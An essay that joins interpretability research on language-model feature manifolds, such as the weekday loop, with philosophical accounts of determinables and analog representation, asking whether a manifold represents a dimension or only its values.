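# Do neural manifolds represent dimensions or values? Analog representation and the content of network features

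## Dimensions, values and points in a network's activation space

A neural network is a program that turns its input into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce an output. In a language model, the input is text and the output is a prediction of the next token (a word or a fragment of one). Any information the model has extracted from the text by a middle layer must be in that layer's numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent.

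Some of the lists form simple shapes. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that in two small language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the lists for the seven days of the week lie in calendar order around a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. To describe such a model, we have to say what the loop represents. The loop as a whole may represent position in the week, with each point on it representing one day, or perhaps only the points represent anything. The answer matters because interpretability researchers attach short written labels to the things they find in networks, and they have to decide whether a label belongs to a point, a direction or the whole loop.

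### Activations, directions and features

An activation is the list of numbers that a layer holds while it processes one piece of input. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called activation space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. In language models, *d* is in the hundreds or thousands.

Interest in the arrows comes partly from a 2013 finding about word vectors, described by Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", and this difference is an arrow that seems to stand for gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalizes this to the claim that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularized the phrase in 2022, and Lee and colleagues count 612 papers that had used it by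 December 2025, 447 of them from that year. The oldest, from 1976, is about how people encode numerical samples, not about neural networks. The strong form of the hypothesis covers all features, and Lee and colleagues list the weekday loop among its counterexamples. The weak form covers only some features.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the hypothesis as an equation. For a text *t*, the activation is

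*f*(*t*) = *z*₁(*t*)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*t*)*a*₂ + … + *z*ₘ(*t*)*a*ₘ

where each *a* is a fixed direction and each *z* is a number for how strongly that feature applies to the text. A sentence about a happy cat would give a sum with a good deal of the cat direction and a good deal of the happy direction in it. To read a feature back out, one multiplies the activation by a second vector, a linear probe, which has to respond to the cat direction and ignore the happy one.

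How well a probe works depends on how one describes the feature the model might represent. Lee and colleagues describe how, in 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained probes on a model of the board game Othello. Probes for black against white pieces were right 62 to 75 per cent of the time, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" on the same board reached 99 per cent at the fourth of the model's seven layers.

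A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably needs many more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent features with directions that are nearly at right angles, which causes a little interference between them. This can work because only a few features apply to any one text. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most *k* features are active at a time, a number of dimensions proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough to store *m* features and read them back with linear probes, within a fixed margin of error. Squaring the total number of features therefore no more than doubles this bound, while doubling the number active at once quadruples it.

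Superposition makes activations hard to read because many features overlap in them. To separate these features, researchers train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on stored activations from the first. The SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalizes both inaccurate copies and the use of too many entries. Each entry, with its direction and its strength of activation, is called a latent. One latent in the model Claude 3 Sonnet is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its strength, the model's output shifted towards the bridge. People or other language models label a latent by describing what the texts that activate it have in common.

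Much of the disagreement about the loop comes from different definitions of "feature". For Garg and colleagues, a feature is a function from texts to single numbers, and it exists whether or not any model represents it. Engels and colleagues allow a feature to have several numbers at once. They call it irreducible if it can't be split into independent parts (as a place's latitude and longitude might be) or into parts that never occur together (as breeds of dog might be). So "Tuesday" is a feature in Garg and colleagues' sense, and "day of the week" is one in Engels and colleagues' sense.

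A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space on which the activations for the values of one dimension lie in order. There are several well-known examples besides the weekdays. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots the years of the twentieth century along a curve in GPT-2, and *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes a sphere for the positions of stars. On the standard picture, a feature such as the Eiffel Tower is either present in a text or absent from it. Modell and colleagues add that a feature can also have a value, as when the colour present is a particular orange.

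Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, admit that the word "manifold" is "partly convention" and "partly hope", because nobody has established that these structures meet the strict mathematical definition. For weekdays, the model produces seven clusters of activations, and a researcher draws the curve through them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, conclude from their tests that the days behave like seven discrete states in a circle and not like a continuous ring. It is therefore safer to read "loop" as seven points in cyclic order.

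*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that a network that compresses and reconstructs one-dimensional features can also produce ordered circles, so a circle alone does not refute the idea that features are single directions.

*The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example of the labelling problem. It describes a curve of words ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end through "car" to "wire" at the other. Twenty-three SAE latents together reconstruct the curve. Their labels include words beginning with "Hor", tokens starting with "Dor" and occurrences of the word "Corporate", and none mentions rhyme. Whether those labels are wrong, incomplete or adequate depends on what the curve and its parts represent.

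### Determinables and determinates

Philosophers call a range such as colour a determinable, and the values in it, such as red, its determinates. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson introduced these terms in *Logic, Part I* (1921), where he compared "Red is a colour" with "Plato is a man". Plato and Socrates both count as men because the adjective "human" applies to both, but Johnson could find no further adjective that red, yellow and green share. He thought they belong together because of the special way they differ. A surface can't be both red and blue in the same place, though it can be both red and circular.

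Determinates of one determinable exclude one another, so a surface that is red all over is not also blue all over. Determinates can also be compared by how much they differ, as red differs more from yellow than from orange. Such comparisons often put the determinates in an order, with orange between red and yellow. Johnson noted that this order may be continuous, so that there is always another determinate between any two, or discrete, so that each has a next one. It may also be cyclic. The days of the week are both discrete and cyclic, so which days lie between Monday and Wednesday depends on the direction. Tuesday lies between them going forward from Monday, and the other four days lie between them going backward.

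The relation also comes in levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* gives the example of red, which is a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet. Likewise, Tuesday is a determinate of position in the week, and Tuesday afternoon is a determinate of Tuesday. Determinates exclude each other only within a level, so a meeting that begins on Tuesday afternoon also begins on Tuesday, but it cannot also begin on Wednesday. A determinate is also not the determinable plus some separate ingredient, since nothing independent of colour can be added to colour to give red.

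These rules have exceptions. A sauce can be sweet and sour at once, and it is unclear whether a pentagon is closer in shape to a square or to a hexagon. Another exception concerns representation. An object with a determinable normally has some determinate of it at every level of specificity, so a real speckled hen has a definite number of spots, but an imagined one may have spots without having any particular number of them.

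In 2006 the philosopher Eric Funkhouser described the relation between determinables and determinates in spatial terms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his account, a determinable has "determination dimensions", the respects in which its determinates can differ. For colour they are hue, saturation and brightness. For sound they include pitch, volume and timbre, an example that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Logical Structure of Kinds* takes from Funkhouser's later book. If these dimensions are the axes of a space, the whole space corresponds to the determinable, each point to a fully specific determinate, and each region to a less specific one. Red is a region of colour space, and scarlet is a smaller region inside it.

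### Vehicle and content

Funkhouser's space differs from a feature manifold, although they look much alike and are easily confused. A representation has a vehicle, which is the physical or computational state that does the representing, and a content, which is what it represents. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents, so the word "scarlet" in black ink is a black vehicle whose content concerns red. The points of Funkhouser's space are properties, such as shades of colour, so the space belongs with content, whereas the points of a feature manifold are activations, which are vehicles.

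Modell and colleagues distinguish the two mathematically. They begin with a set of values, such as the hues on a colour wheel, and a distance between them. A function maps each value to a direction in activation space, and the resulting directions form the manifold. They hypothesise that this function is continuous and never maps two values to the same direction, and then test this hypothesis.

Both the content of an activation and the activation itself can be described in terms of determinables and determinates. Position in the week is a determinable, and Tuesday is a determinate of it. Lying somewhere on the loop is likewise a determinable property of an activation, and lying at one exact spot is a determinate of that property. The content and the activation need not be equally specific. An activation is always an exact list of numbers, even if its content is as vague as "some time early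 in the week". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Wilson's suggestion of a similar gap in perception, where the properties people perceive may be fully determinate while features of the perceiving are only determinable.

At a given layer and token, the model has one activation. The loop is a set of activations that the model produces on different tokens or texts, so no single place in the network holds all seven at once.

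### The weekday circle in numbers

Real weekday loops are irregular and lie in a space of very many dimensions, so a simplified version is easier to think about. In this version, the days lie on a circle of radius 1 in a plane and are numbered from Monday, *k* = 0, to Sunday, *k* = 6. Day *k* is at the angle 2π*k*/7, so neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees apart. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43).

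The straight-line distance between two points on this circle, when an angle θ separates them, is 2 sin(θ/2). This gives

- Monday to Tuesday: 2 sin(π/7) ≈ 0.87
- Monday to Thursday: 2 sin(3π/7) ≈ 1.95

In the calendar, Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is, but in the plane it is only about 2.25 times as far, because the straight line cuts across the circle. Along the circumference, the distances are 0.90 and 2.69 radii, and the ratio is exactly three. Friday is as far from Monday as Thursday is, because it is three days away in the other direction. This idealised circle is fairly close to what Gupta and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B, where neighbouring days were separated by angles of 44.3 to 59.8 degrees and a typical distance of about 0.90 radii.

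Suppose now that the model reads "Tuesday" and its activation lands at (0.62, 0.78).

On the unit-label view, each unit or direction has its own content, which a separate label can state. The plane then contains seven labelled directions, and the activation represents Tuesday because it lies along the direction labelled "Tuesday". The directions overlap (the dot product of Monday's and Tuesday's is 0.62, where a right angle would give 0), but each keeps its own label. One could also label the two axes. The horizontal coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday, so its label might be "closeness to Monday". Either way, the circle is just the arrangement of the labelled items and has no further content.

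On the dimension view, the circle itself represents a determinable, position in the week, and the point at (0.62, 0.78) represents Tuesday as one determinate of it. A label for the point is therefore incomplete if it leaves out the dimension.

On the state-only view, only the activation present at a given time can represent something. The activation at (0.62, 0.78) represents Tuesday, but the circle as a whole is never present, so it represents nothing. The circle is the code by which the activation represents Tuesday, like a table of Morse signals, which is not itself a message.

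So all three views agree that the activation represents Tuesday. They disagree about whether the set of seven points also represents position in the week, beyond what each point represents when it occurs. If the set does not, they still disagree about whether Tuesday's point represents Tuesday because of its own direction or because of where it lies relative to the other six.

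## What makes a representation analog, and whether a circle of weekdays is one

In a liquid thermometer, a column 20 centimetres high represents 20 °C partly because of where that height falls among the heights the column can have. Taller columns represent higher temperatures, so one can compare two temperatures by comparing two heights. Philosophers call this kind of representation analog. If the weekday loop works the same way, Tuesday's point represents Tuesday at least partly because of its place among the other six points, not only because of its own direction. But philosophers disagree about what makes a representation analog, and they wrote most of their definitions with temperatures and lengths in mind, which, unlike weekdays, can be greater or less.

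### Continuity, limits on use, and mirroring

Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, sorts the many definitions of "analog" into three conceptions. On the continuous conception, analog representations vary smoothly. Nelson Goodman's classic 1968 version requires density, meaning that between any two marks in the scheme there is a third, and the same is true of the values they represent.

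The practical conception concerns what people can do with a representation. Someone who marks a friend's height on a rope might get it right to the nearest millimetre, but some marks will always be too close together for anyone to tell which is more accurate. John Haugeland concluded in 1981 that people can copy a string of digits perfectly but not an analog representation. Christopher Peacocke applies a similar idea to perception. People can recognise three strokes on a page just by looking, but they can't tell 29 strokes from 28 without counting, so for Peacocke the perception of 29 strokes has analog content.

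On the mirroring conception, differences in the vehicle match differences in what it represents. Roger Shepard explained mental imagery this way, and David Lewis explained analog computers this way in 1971.

Suppose a clock's hour hand advances in small jumps. The clock is analog on the mirroring conception, because the hand's angle still mirrors the time of day. It isn't analog on the continuous conception, because the hand has only a limited number of positions, or on the practical one, because anyone can tell those positions apart and copy them exactly.

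*Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) describes a component of twentieth-century analog computers in which a rotating switch makes the voltage jump, for example from 9.6 volts to 7.5, with nothing in between. Haugeland had called a nearly identical device digital. Maley replies that digital computers represent a number by its name, not by an amount. In binary, nine is 1001 and ten is 1010, so going from nine to ten raises one circuit element's voltage, lowers another's and leaves two unchanged. The string doesn't get larger, whereas an analog computer that represents the numbers as nine and ten volts uses a larger voltage for the larger number.

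If analog representation had to be continuous, the weekday loop would not qualify, because Gupta and colleagues found seven discrete states there. On the mirroring account, the loop could still be analog. *Analog Representation and the Parts Principle* (Kulvicki 2015) also sets aside the contrast between smooth and discrete. It argues that analog representations share a structure with what they represent, which lets people search them for content at many levels of abstraction. For example, someone can read a thermometer as showing a warm day, a temperature in the low twenties or 21.4 °C, each more determinate than the last.

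### Magnitudes and their ratios

Peacocke sums up analog representation as "the representation of magnitudes, by magnitudes". How much this covers depends on what a magnitude is. Peacocke (2014), in *Magnitudes*, distinguishes magnitude-types, magnitudes and magnitude-tropes. A magnitude-type is a general kind, such as distance or mass. A magnitude is a specific one of that kind, such as the distance we measure as one metre. A magnitude-trope is the instance of a magnitude in a particular thing. If two rods are each one metre long, they share a magnitude, but each rod's length is a separate trope.

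Magnitude-types and magnitudes correspond fairly well to determinables and determinates. Distance is a determinable, and one metre is a determinate of it. A trope, such as this rod's length, is not a further determinate, because it is no more specific than one metre. It is that length as this rod has it. Peacocke's scheme also has no separate category for a range such as "between one and two metres", which is a determinate of length and has 1.5 metres as a determinate of its own. The most important difference for weekdays is that a determinable need not be a magnitude-type. Colour and position in the week are determinables, but that doesn't give them the structure that magnitudes need.

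Peacocke sets out this structure for extensive magnitudes, such as length, mass and duration, using six axioms from the measurement theorists Patrick Suppes and Joseph Zinnes. One axiom is that adding the same amount to two magnitudes keeps them in the same order. Another is that a sum is always greater than the magnitude you started with. Any two extensive magnitudes of the same type have a definite ratio, so a length of 30 metres is three times a length of 10 metres in any unit.

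Peacocke takes from the logician Dana Scott a way to define sameness of ratio without units or real numbers. Take one pair of magnitudes, *x* and *y*, and another pair, *z* and *w*. The two pairs share a ratio if, for all whole numbers *m* and *n*,

*mx* < *ny* exactly when *mz* < *nw*.

For example, the ratios 4:7 and 5:8 differ because, when *m* = 13 and *n* = 8, 13 × 4 = 52 is less than 8 × 7 = 56, but 13 × 5 = 65 is greater than 8 × 8 = 64. The definition doesn't require both pairs to be of the same type. One metre is to 50 centimetres as 30 seconds is to 15 seconds, so a pair of lengths can preserve the ratio of a pair of durations.

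Positions in the week don't fit these axioms. Saturday is five days after Monday, but adding three more days gives Tuesday, which is only one day after Monday. Ratios fail too, because they depend on the direction of counting. Counting forward from Monday, Thursday is three times as far away as Tuesday, but counting backward it is only two-thirds as far, at four days to Tuesday's six. Elapsed time is still an extensive magnitude, and eight days are longer than five, but position in the week wraps around. Orientation also wraps around, and Beck includes it in his list of Peacocke's extensive magnitudes, so the difficulty isn't limited to calendars.

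### How analog vehicles could explain analog contents

Peacocke's claim about the 29 strokes is about content, and Lewis's claim about voltages is about vehicles. Beck argues that perception is often analog in both respects, and that its contents are analog because its vehicles are.

The argument starts from Weber's law, which says that how well people can tell two magnitudes apart depends on their ratio. A 4-inch line and a 5-inch line are as easy to tell apart as a 40-inch line and a 50-inch line. Suppose the brain represents length by the firing rate of some neurons, and the rate is noisy, so that a 40-inch line usually produces 40 spikes a second but sometimes 39 or 41. People will then often confuse a 40-inch line with a 39-inch one and almost never with a 20-inch one. (To get Weber's law exactly, the noise has to grow with the rate, or the rate has to follow the logarithm of the length.)

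If the brain used binary digits instead, it would represent 40 as 101000. Noise that flipped one digit could turn this into 100000, which is 32, but turning it into 100111, which is 39, would take four flips. We would therefore not expect people to confuse similar lengths more often than dissimilar ones, unless the noise were tailored to produce that result. Beck grants that this is not a proof, but thinks mirroring vehicles best explain why recognition gets gradually harder as magnitudes grow. In Beck's view, this gradual change makes the content analog.

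The same reasoning applies to the idealised weekday circle. Tuesday's point is 0.87 from Wednesday's and 1.95 from Friday's, so small random disturbances would turn Tuesday into Wednesday more often than into Friday. If the seven days lay in directions at right angles to one another, every pair would be 1.41 apart and the two errors would be equally likely.

Beck counts content as digital if recognition stays equally easy across the range, as it does for one, two and three strokes. On an evenly spaced circle, every day is equally easy to recognise. If we extend Beck's criterion from perception to the weekday circle, we get the awkward result that its vehicles are analog but their contents are digital, so analog vehicles do not always have analog contents.

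### Maley's definition

Maley has given the most exact version of the mirroring conception. According to *Structural Representation Is Analog Representation* (2026), a representation *R* of a quantity *Q* is analog, with resolution *r*, if it meets three conditions:

- *R* has a property *P* whose amount specifies the amount of *Q*.
- The amount of *P* is a monotonic function of the amount of *Q*, and this function is a homomorphism from *Q* to *P*.
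- An increase or decrease in *P* always reflects an increase or decrease in *Q*, but a change in *Q* shows up in *P* only if it is larger than *r*.

A monotonic function never reverses direction. A homomorphism is a map that preserves some relation. Here the relation is order, so a thermometer's column is never higher at a lower temperature than at a higher one. Maley's 2020 paper also allows functions that reverse the order throughout, as in a thermometer whose column falls when the temperature rises.

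Maley's example is a thermometer that represents 0 to 100 °C with a column that rises from 0 to 100 centimetres in one-centimetre steps. The column has 101 possible heights, but the range contains infinitely many temperatures, or at least far more than 101, so different temperatures must share a height. Maley therefore rejects isomorphism, which would pair each temperature with its own height. Maley thinks that restoring the pairing by supposing the thermometer represents only 101 temperatures confuses the instrument with the world. A stopwatch that marks seconds and one that marks milliseconds measure the same time at different resolutions. In *Icons, Magnitudes, and their Parts*, Maley suggests treating all the times that share one position of the hand as equivalent.

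A suitable resolution *r* also lets us ignore jitter. A second hand may quiver after each tick without representing a new time. Similarly, activations for "Tuesday" vary from one text to another, but we can count the whole cluster as one position.

For Maley, the order that an analog representation preserves must be one its magnitudes already have, because anyone can invent an order. Suppose a thermometer represents 0 °C by a column 12 centimetres high, 1 °C by one of 44 and 2 °C by one of 5. We could define a relation on which 12 comes before 44 and 44 before 5, and the map from temperatures to heights would then technically preserve order. Maley does not count this as analog, because the relation has nothing to do with how tall the columns are.

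### Structural representation and its critics

Cognitive scientists often describe maps, and some patterns of brain activity, as structural representations. Nicholas Shea defined these in 2014 as collections of representations in which a relation between vehicles represents a relation between the things they represent. Maley argues that structural representation and analog representation are the same thing. Thermometers look simpler than maps only because they vary in one dimension. In a greyscale photograph, the grey level at each point mirrors the brightness of a point in the scene, and the points' horizontal and vertical positions mirror positions in the scene. Even a shopping centre plan that marks only locations preserves distances and directions, which are magnitudes.

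Marco Facchin disagrees. Maley reports that Facchin distinguishes four notions of "structural representation", two of which matter here. A "map" is a single vehicle with its own structure, like a photograph, while a "space" is a range of vehicles, like the possible heights of the liquid in a thermometer. Maley answers that each pixel of a photograph could count as a vehicle, and that a grid of thermometers read together would make a heat map. In Facchin's terms the weekday loop is a space, since only one of its points occurs at a given layer and token. Maley's reply shows that maps and spaces can mirror things in the same way, but not that a range of states that occur at different times is itself a representation, as a photograph is. The dimension view and the state-only view differ on this second point.

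Artiga (2023), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, examines structuralism, the view that a mechanism is clearly representational, rather than a mere detector, because it exploits structural correspondences. As Maley reports it, Artiga objects that a correspondence may exist without being used. Neighbouring neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field, but that layout may just be a by-product of how the brain saves energy as it develops, and later processing may not use it. The weekday loop could also be a by-product, since Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues obtained ordered circles from a network that only compressed one-dimensional features. Maley accepts the point, since a statue in Maley's office warms and cools with the air around it but does not represent the air's temperature. The definition of analog representation classifies representations,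 but other evidence is needed to show that something is a representation.

Lee, Myers and Rabin (2022) define analog systems by their rules of interpretation, which map structure in the vehicles onto structure in what they represent. They think being analog comes in degrees. As Maley describes their view, the ideal is an isomorphism, and a scheme that departs from it in one place is almost analog. Beck objects that Lee and colleagues rely on intuitions about invented cases and don't show that degrees help explain perception. But a graded account is useful for weekdays, because a scheme that goes wrong at only one point in the week might be almost analog.

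Maley also distinguishes analog representations from simple indicators, using the conveyor belt at a supermarket checkout. One kind of sensor stops the belt when the shopping breaks a beam of light. Another measures the distance to the shopping and stops the belt when that distance falls below a threshold. Both sensors are either on or off, but one could refine the distance sensor to give ten readings or a thousand, whereas a beam is either broken or not. Maley concludes that an on-off indicator is a limiting case of analog representation only if there is an underlying magnitude that a finer version could represent.

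An activation's dot product with the direction labeled "Tuesday" on the unit-label view is 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and −0.90 for Friday and Saturday. A unit that responds only when this dot product is above 0.8 would look like a simple Tuesday detector, but it would be more like the distance sensor than the beam.

### Fitting the definition to a circle

On Maley's definition, some property of the activation has to keep increasing, or keep decreasing, as position in the week increases. This is impossible on a full circle. If the amount increased at every step from Monday to Sunday, and again from Sunday to Monday, Monday's amount would be less than itself. The angle around the circle, for example, rises from 0 degrees on Monday to about 309 on Sunday and then drops back to 0. The horizontal coordinate falls from Monday to Thursday, stays level on Friday and then rises.

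Clocks have this problem too. A second hand's angle drops from 354 degrees to 0 at the end of each minute, while time keeps increasing. Yet Beck and Maley both use clocks as standard examples of analog representation, so it would be strange to deny that the weekday circle is analog just because it is a circle. There are at least four ways to adapt the definition.

The simplest way to apply Maley's conditions to the circle is to cut it. If the week begins on Monday, the angle increases from the first day to the last, and the conditions hold with a resolution of one day. Maley treats the clock this way, taking the second hand to show the seconds since some reference time. But the cut puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends of the order, although they are neighbours in the calendar and on the loop. The circle also doesn't mark a place to cut, because the gap between Sunday and Monday is the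 same size as the others. With seven places to cut and two directions, there are fourteen possible orders, and the circle fits them all equally well. A cut makes sense if the model is calculating how many days are left in the week, but then the cut comes from the task rather than the loop.

What the fourteen orders share, apart from direction, is a cyclic order. This is a relation among three things instead of two. Let *C*(*a*, *b*, *c*) mean that, going forward from *a*, one reaches *b* before *c*. Then *C*(Monday, Tuesday, Thursday) is true and *C*(Monday, Thursday, Tuesday) is false. The relation obeys strict rules of its own:

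- If *C*(*a*, *b*, *c*), then *C*(*b*, *c*, *a*).
- If *C*(*a*, *b*, *c*), then not *C*(*a*, *c*, *b*).
- If *C*(*a*, *b*, *c*) and *C*(*a*, *c*, *d*), then *C*(*a*, *b*, *d*).
- For any three different members, either *C*(*a*, *b*, *c*) or *C*(*a*, *c*, *b*).

Points on a circle also have a cyclic order, so we can replace "monotonic" in Maley's definition with the condition that the map preserves *C* wherever the points are distinct. The weekday circle meets this condition. The condition is fairly strict, since only one of the 360 ways to arrange seven days around a circle, ignoring rotations and reflections, is calendar order. The order also follows from where the points lie, so it isn't invented like the order of the scrambled thermometer.

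A cyclic order can also be useful, because a network could add three days to any day with a single rotation. Three-sevenths of a full turn takes Monday to Thursday and Saturday to Tuesday. Peacocke describes analog computation as operating on magnitudes to produce further magnitudes, and this rotation would be the cyclic counterpart. But the shape of the loop doesn't determine which direction is forward, since a circle that runs clockwise seen from one side of its plane runs anticlockwise seen from the other. Maley's definition also leaves direction open, because it allows both rising and falling functions.

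Another option is to require order only locally. The circle meets this requirement because the angle increases with the day over any stretch of the week shorter than a full turn. Most uses of a clock need only local order. If the second hand has moved from 58 to 2, four seconds have probably passed. But local order doesn't distinguish the loop from seven days along a straight line, or from a curve that goes around twice before closing. The order of two days can also differ between overlapping stretches. Monday comes before Thursday in the stretch from Monday to Friday, but after it in the stretch from Thursday to the next Tuesday.

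The last option is to treat each day as a pair of coordinates and apply Maley's definition to each coordinate. The horizontal coordinate falls as one moves away from Monday in either direction, so it is a monotonic function of distance from Monday. Maley counts a similar case in the brain as analog, in which some neurons fire fastest when a line is at one particular angle and more slowly as it turns away in either direction. The vertical coordinate likewise falls with distance from the point three-quarters of the way from Tuesday to Wednesday. Together, the two coordinates distinguish all seven days.

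This passes Maley's test, but only by changing which quantities are represented. They are now closeness to Monday and closeness to a moment that has no name, and rotating the axes gives a different pair. The coordinates are also not independent. A point in a photograph can have any combination of horizontal and vertical positions, but on the circle each horizontal coordinate goes with at most two vertical ones. Without that restriction, the points would not form a circle. Engels and colleagues' test for irreducible features, those that cannot be split into independent parts, also suggests that the coordinates depend on each other.

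Of the four, cyclic order describes the loop best, because the days and the points share it without our adding a starting point or choosing axes arbitrarily. But in a cyclic order, no day or point is greater or less than another, so accepting it means giving up the formula that magnitudes represent magnitudes, at least for positions.

Maley could reply that the circle does preserve magnitudes, the intervals between days. Going the shorter way around, two different days are one, two or three days apart, and the straight-line distances between their points are 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 respectively, so a longer interval always goes with a longer distance. Maley treats maps the same way, counting the distance between two locations as a magnitude but not a single location. This is a good reply, and it supports calling the circle a structural representation. But it shows only that the relation between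 two days' points is analog, not that Tuesday's point alone is an analog representation of Tuesday in the way that a 20-centimetre column is an analog representation of 20 °C.

In *Structural and Analog Representation*, a shorter statement of the thesis, Maley allows that some representations might be structural but not analog. The weekday circle is a good candidate for such a representation if "analog" requires each vehicle to have more or less of something. If preserving intervals or cyclic order is enough, the circle is analog.

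### Years and counts on a bent curve

Years and character counts don't repeat, so they have the order that Maley's definition needs. Character counts can also be added and have ratios, so 40 characters are twice as many as 20. But the year 2000 is not twice the year 1000 in any useful sense, although the interval from 1900 to 1950 is twice the interval from 1900 to 1925. In this respect, dates are like temperatures, which Peacocke says form a "difference system" and not an extensive one.

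The difficulty with years and counts is deciding which property of the vehicle to measure. Suppose the counts from 0 to 100 are spaced evenly, 3 degrees apart, along a 300-degree arc of a circle of radius 1. Distance along the arc from the point for 0 increases with every count. Straight-line distance increases only up to 60, which lies directly opposite 0, and then decreases, so the points for 20 and 100 are both exactly 1 from the point for 0. The representation would therefore count as analog if the property *P* were distance along the arc, but not if it were straight-line distance.

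How much a curve bends therefore affects whether a linear probe can recover the order of its points. If the arc covered less than half the circle, the points would stay in order along some straight direction, and a linear probe could read the order from it. An arc of 300 degrees has no such direction in its plane, so recovering the order requires either two coordinates or some way to follow the curve. Real curves in activation space can also bend through more than two dimensions.

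### Whether position on a manifold is a magnitude

Maley's 2020 definition requires a "physical quantity". One objection is that, if we take this requirement strictly, no neural network on an ordinary chip has analog representations, whatever shapes its activations form. Neural networks usually run on digital hardware, which stores each number in an activation as a string of binary digits, and Maley argues that such strings are not larger or smaller than one another.

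But the same network could run the same calculation on an analog chip, and it would be odd if this changed what its activations represent. It makes more sense to treat the computational state, the list of numbers, as the vehicle and to ask about magnitudes at that level. Beck's argument about noise supports this choice. Activations for the same day differ from text to text because their numbers shift somewhat, not because the hardware flips digits at random, so how easily two days are confused depends on how close their values are. Maley also mentions large language models as systems in which to look for analog representations.

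A single coordinate is a number, so it can clearly be larger or smaller. An activation's position along a curve is less straightforward, because it depends on where the curve runs, which researchers work out from the activations on many other texts. The height of a column of mercury, by contrast, doesn't depend on its height at other times. We can write a function that takes any activation near the curve and returns its position, but we could do the same for randomly scattered points by numbering them and joining them in that order, as in the scrambled thermometer example.

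For Peacocke, whether a number is a genuine magnitude depends on whether it explains anything. For any continent, one can add up the heights in metres of the highest mountain in each country and divide by the number of cars on the continent. The result is well defined but explains nothing, so it is not a genuine magnitude. Peacocke says the same question arises about Charles Spearman's *g*, a number calculated from people's scores on several mental tests. Statisticians can define *g* exactly, but that doesn't settle whether it explains anything.

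As with *g*, position on a manifold is a genuine magnitude of the vehicle if it explains what the network does next, that is, if activations further along the curve have correspondingly different effects because they are further along. It may not, because later layers mostly begin by taking weighted sums of an activation's numbers, and a weighted sum measures distance along a straight line, not along a curve. A network might combine several such sums and in effect follow the curve, or it might use each sum separately, in which case only researchers would be using the curve. Researchers can test which is true by moving activations along the curve and observing the output.

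## The view that each unit has its own content

On the unit-label view, researchers can describe a network without mentioning curves if later layers respond separately to each direction in an activation. The units can be directions, SAE latents or neurons. A neuron is a part of the network that outputs one of the numbers in an activation.

### Three separate claims

People who hold the unit-label view usually accept three claims. One is semantic atomism, the claim that what a unit represents does not depend on what any other unit represents. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended atomism about human concepts. He argued that the concept DOG is about dogs because of a lawlike causal connection between dogs and the concept, so a thinker could in principle have DOG without having ANIMAL. Likewise, on the unit-label view, a latent could represent Tuesday in a network that represented no other day.

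The unit-vehicle claim is that single units, not groups of units or positions on a curve, do the representing. The narrow-label claim is that a unit's correct label names one value or a small range of values, such as "Tuesday" or "the 1920s", but not the dimension.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A latent whose strength rose steadily with temperature would be a single vehicle, but its label would have to be "temperature" rather than a particular value. An exam grade of B is also a single vehicle, and it stands for a narrow range of marks, but it gets its meaning from a scale that also includes A and C. So atomism is false of grades, though the other two claims are true.

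In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call activations decomposable if they split into features whose meaning doesn't depend on the values of the other features. This property is easy to confuse with atomism, but evidence that a network is decomposable is not yet evidence for atomism. Exam grades are decomposable in this sense, because one student's B means the same whatever grade another student gets. But a B would mean something else on a scale with no A, so its meaning still depends on the other grades on the scale.

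### From toy models to millions of latents

Elhage and colleagues wanted networks to be decomposable because nobody can hold a whole network in mind, and they hoped to understand it one feature at a time. They found "feature" hard to define. Counting any function of the input would include mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude anything a network discovered before we did. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

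In one experiment, researchers trained a tiny network to squeeze five artificial features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them in a pentagon. This pentagon doesn't represent any dimension, because its corners stand for unrelated things. So a tidy arrangement can arise just because units have to share space. The weekday loop is harder to explain this way, since its order matches the calendar and unrelated features have no natural order.

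A year later, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. ("Monosemantic" means having one meaning.) One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The SAE they studied most had 4,096 latents. One of the researchers scored samples from neurons and latents without knowing which were which, and a score above 8 meant that the sample was fairly easy to interpret. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents.

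Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are only a convenient description. They did find some evidence that models are composed of features. For each of the four latents they examined most closely, a second model with a different random starting point had a close counterpart, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.92.

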